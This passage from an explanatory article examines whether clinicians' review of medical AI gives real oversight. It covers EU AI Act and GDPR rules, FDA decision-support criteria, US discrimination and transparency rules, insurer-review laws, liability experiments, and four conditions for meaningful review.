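The requirement on automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. A radiologist may know about automation bias and still accept a wrong result because she has 80 more scans to read. In the experiments with students and online recruits, general warnings about AI error didn't reliably reduce mistakes, so awareness may not help her much even when she has time.

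### Rules that start in 2028

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which were due to apply to some high-risk systems from August 2026. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as emergency triage.

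Even then, many existing products will be exempt. If a developer puts a system on the market before the deadline and doesn't significantly change its design, the high-risk rules don't apply to the developer or to the hospitals that use it. The developer can keep selling new copies of the same model, so a hospital could buy an X-ray classifier in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, which may extend the rules to some public hospitals.

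The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, where other product law gives equivalent protection. Such a limit would be hard to justify for human oversight of medical devices. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of prostate cancer software, points out that the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight.

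A bigger change could come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the law on medical devices. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the proposal would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products. Under the Omnibus, Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to products in that part. The Omnibus moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

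Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus doesn't require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. It also allows hospitals to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. That removes one legal obstacle to the audits that reviewers need, but it doesn't require anyone to carry them out.

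Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act. Hospitals that break the rules on high-risk systems could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The delay therefore gives them useful time to prepare, but it also leaves patients without the protection for at least another year.

### When human review weakens a patient's rights

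Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most exceptions include a right to human intervention. Article 22 usually doesn't apply when a clinician makes the final decision, so a clinician's review, which is meant to protect patients, can also remove their right to challenge the software.

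European data-protection authorities have tried to stop companies from using a token reviewer to avoid Article 22. Under their guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In England, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

The credit-scoring case from 2023 concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

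In a case against a European hospital, a patient's lawyer could cite a high agreement rate, such as the 98% that Legion's pilot in Utah requires, as evidence that the physicians draw strongly on the software. The hospital could reply that the physicians examined every case and found the software correct. A high agreement rate is consistent with both explanations, so a court would need to know how the physicians reviewed the cases.

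The argument is stronger for patients whom no clinician considers. The US care-programme algorithm prompted doctors only about patients above the 55th percentile. If a European hospital used such a system, a patient below the cut-off could say that the software alone had decided not to consider her for extra care. She would still have to convince a court that missing out on the programme affected her significantly.

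The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the changes were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus became law.

### The US test of independent review

In the US, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. A 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation by the FDA, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

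- It doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional, so tools for patients don't qualify.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

An X-ray classifier fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A cardiovascular risk calculator may meet all four. If it does, the FDA doesn't assess it before hospitals use it, and the clinician's expected review takes the place of the FDA's.

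The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Its recommendations aren't legally binding. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion identify the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

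Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation was generally a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it doesn't define. According to the National Law Review, the new guidance also doesn't explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate. A developer might say that a statin is the only appropriate drug for someone with Helen's risk, but taking no drug is also a reasonable choice.

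Urgency counts against independent review. In its guidance, the FDA considers how quickly the clinician must decide and how automated the software is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. The move is sensible because a doctor with two minutes to respond to an alert can't read a description of its validation.

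But the test concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and it doesn't require evidence that clinicians catch errors. A developer could provide everything the FDA recommends, and users could still accept most of the software's wrong recommendations. In the experiment with deliberately biased models, heat maps showed clinicians some of the basis for each prediction but didn't measurably reduce the harm.

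### Rules on discrimination and transparency

A 2024 civil-rights rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, 45 CFR 92.210, also forbids US hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software.

The rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. It does not specify how. A hospital might require clinicians to review the recommendations as one of its measures, but there is little evidence that this reduces discrimination.

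Almost every risk score uses age, so a hospital that searches for sensitive inputs will have a long list of tools, and the search can still miss the cause of a bias. The care-programme algorithm used age and sex but not race. A hospital would have had to list it, but those inputs would not have shown that using cost as the label put Black patients at a disadvantage. The general ban on discrimination also covers tools that use none of the listed characteristics, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for those tools.

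A separate federal rule gives reviewers some of the information they need. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record software to give users access to 31 items of information about any predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, what its training data contained, how well it performed in outside tests and how the developer assessed its fairness. For some items, the developer can state that the information isn't available.

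This would help with errors that a doctor can't discover from her own patients. A doctor who reads that nobody has tested a score on people with HIV knows to be careful with it. But few doctors will read 31 items between appointments, so a specialist at the hospital would need to turn them into a short warning. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping the requirement. Regardless of the federal rule, a hospital that wants the information can make it a condition of buying the software.

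### Signing an insurer's refusal

Some US states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such a refusal individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

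These laws respond to problems like one ProPublica reported in 2023. It found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in all. If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 70 full-time doctors. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

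Neither state sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per doctor. An insurer that needs 70 reviewers but employs five can still collect all the signatures, and a regulator would have to examine the timing records to discover that nobody could have read the files. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that in hospitals, too, a nominal human check can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

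### Blamed for following advice, or for rejecting it

A doctor can be sued for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and they don't automatically treat the software's advice as the standard.

Overriding a software warning takes a doctor more effort than accepting it. In the thyroid example that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe, a doctor who accepts the warning orders a biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancer.

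To test how the public assigns blame, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors. Each read one of four scenarios in which a doctor got advice from AI and the patient was later harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably when they had followed advice to give standard care. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection.

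In a later experiment, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

| What the AI reported | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

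Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had found what she missed. If the AI had missed it too, they blamed her only slightly less, or no less, than if she had used no AI. In the brain-bleed case, participants blamed her less when they were told how often the AI made errors.

People reading a summary online don't hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The radiologist in the second experiment was always wrong, so the experiment can't show how jurors would treat one who followed a false alarm and ordered an unnecessary procedure.

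Still, a doctor who expected to be judged this way would have a reason to accept too many warnings. Suppose the thyroid specialist thinks a flagged lump has a 10% chance of being cancer, and a missed cancer does five times as much harm as a needless biopsy. If she sends 100 such patients for a biopsy, catching the 10 cancers prevents 50 units of harm, but the 90 needless biopsies cause 90, so overriding the warning is better on average. But patients are much more likely to sue over the 10 missed cancers than over the 90 needless biopsies.

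Patients can also sue the hospital or the developer. In the US, developers often argue that the clinician was responsible for checking the software, and their contracts may pass the cost of claims to the hospital. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will be able to claim from a system's manufacturer without proving negligence, but they will still have to show that the system was defective and caused the harm. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on negligence claims involving AI.

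### Who should answer for the decision

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. That recommendation assumes that busy doctors can look after patients and detect errors in software whose workings they can't see. Many hospital risk scores and general-purpose language models have had no regulatory assessment, so the doctor may be the first person outside the developer or the hospital's own technical team to check them.

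Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call this oversight symbolic. Besides time pressure, they argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no reviewer sees, and that a single reviewer whom the rules treat as neutral may not notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They also consider constant human review unrealistic in many poorer countries, where one clinician may have an enormous number of patients.

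Small patient numbers support their second point, since a doctor who sees too few Black patients to notice a gap in missed cases will see even fewer older Black women. But not every kind of review is "symbolic." Clinicians in the Nairobi clinics made fewer documented errors when they used software whose advice they could reject, and radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD flagged cancers that the AI had not.

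Abulibdeh and colleagues propose making the organisations that design and use the software liable for its failures. They also want communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and clinicians to treat the software's output as one opinion among several in a clinical discussion. Liability would give hospitals a financial reason to pay for reviewers' time. But hospitals might also protect themselves by forbidding clinicians to override the software, so clinicians would need a protected right to disagree with it.

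In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) divides governance between national bodies, hospitals and individual clinicians. He argues that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for their share, and that the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician no longer fits modern practice. He asks how AI standards could account for differences between users. In terms of the accuracy formula, a regulator would assess both the model's accuracy and the final decisions of ordinary clinicians, given their actual rates of repairing and spoiling advice, so a product that works only with an unusually careful reviewer would fail.

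*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. The two physicians argue that clinicians should remain responsible for decisions about care. They accept that AI can match or outperform doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but say that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because someone has to decide which risks the patient should take. Good care often departs from the guideline, they say, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They think a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the result.

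This is compatible with much of what Toro-Tobon and colleagues say. Helen's doctor can reasonably answer for whether she explained the statin, listened to Helen and took account of a recent change in her health, but not for weights that QRISK3's developers chose years ago. The conflict arises when a court or an employer holds the doctor responsible for the weights because she is responsible for the consultation.

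Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is probably true, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. Fear of a lawsuit could lead the thyroid specialist to order the 90 needless biopsies. Their argument is most convincing when the doctor will see the patient again and cares what happens to her, and weakest when the doctor is one of many reviewers approving cases they will never hear about.

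If software eventually makes better decisions alone, as the JAMA authors expect, a doctor could remain answerable for decisions she no longer makes. By Parsons and Rodman's own standard, that wouldn't be real ownership. *Beyond Automation* likewise argues that regulators shouldn't assign responsibility simply by requiring a human signature at the end of an algorithmic process.

### Four conditions for meaningful review

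Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (*npj Digital Medicine*) that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The table applies these conditions to the main rules.

| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to intervene |
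|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Not mentioned, but "necessary support" might include it | Required | Required |
| GDPR Article 22, with official guidance | Reviewer must be competent and consider the data | Not specified | Needed for review to count | Reviewer must be able to change the decision |
| FDA test | Basis of the recommendation | Urgency counts against the software | Not covered | Not covered |
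| 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospital must identify certain inputs | Not covered | Not covered | Hospital must reduce the risk |
| Federal transparency rule | 31 items about a predictive tool | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California and Arizona laws on insurers | Reviewer must consider the individual case | Not specified | Required | Required |

None of the rules guarantees enough time for review. A hospital could train a doctor, give her full authority and an override button, and still expect her to review 60 alerts and see 20 patients in the same day. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26. These could define "necessary support" to include enough time, and require hospitals to record how long reviews take.

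Clinicians can also have less authority in practice than on paper. A junior doctor may be allowed to override the software but have to explain every override to a manager, while accepting its advice requires no explanation. Whether clinicians can intervene also depends on staffing. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says a clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system isn't available, which she can't do if the hospital no longer employs anyone to do the work by hand.

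The same article divides responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. The next table combines the article's proposals with duties from the AI Act and adds some practical details, so not every entry is a legal requirement.

| | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Define the intended use, test the model and document its limits | Test it on local patients, train reviewers and give them time | Learn what it predicts and for whom it may be wrong |
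| For each patient | Show the basis of the recommendation and allow an override | Make sure the reviewer has the record and can act on her decision | Check the inputs, examine the patient and discuss the options |
| When something goes wrong | Correct the model and warn other hospitals | Suspend the system if necessary and report the incident | Treat the patient and report the error |

Under this division, the clinician is responsible for what she could have known about her patient, such as the mistake about Helen's father once Helen has mentioned it. The developer and the health service are responsible for errors that affect a whole group of patients. If a clinician suspects such an error, she has a duty to report it, and someone must be assigned to read her report.
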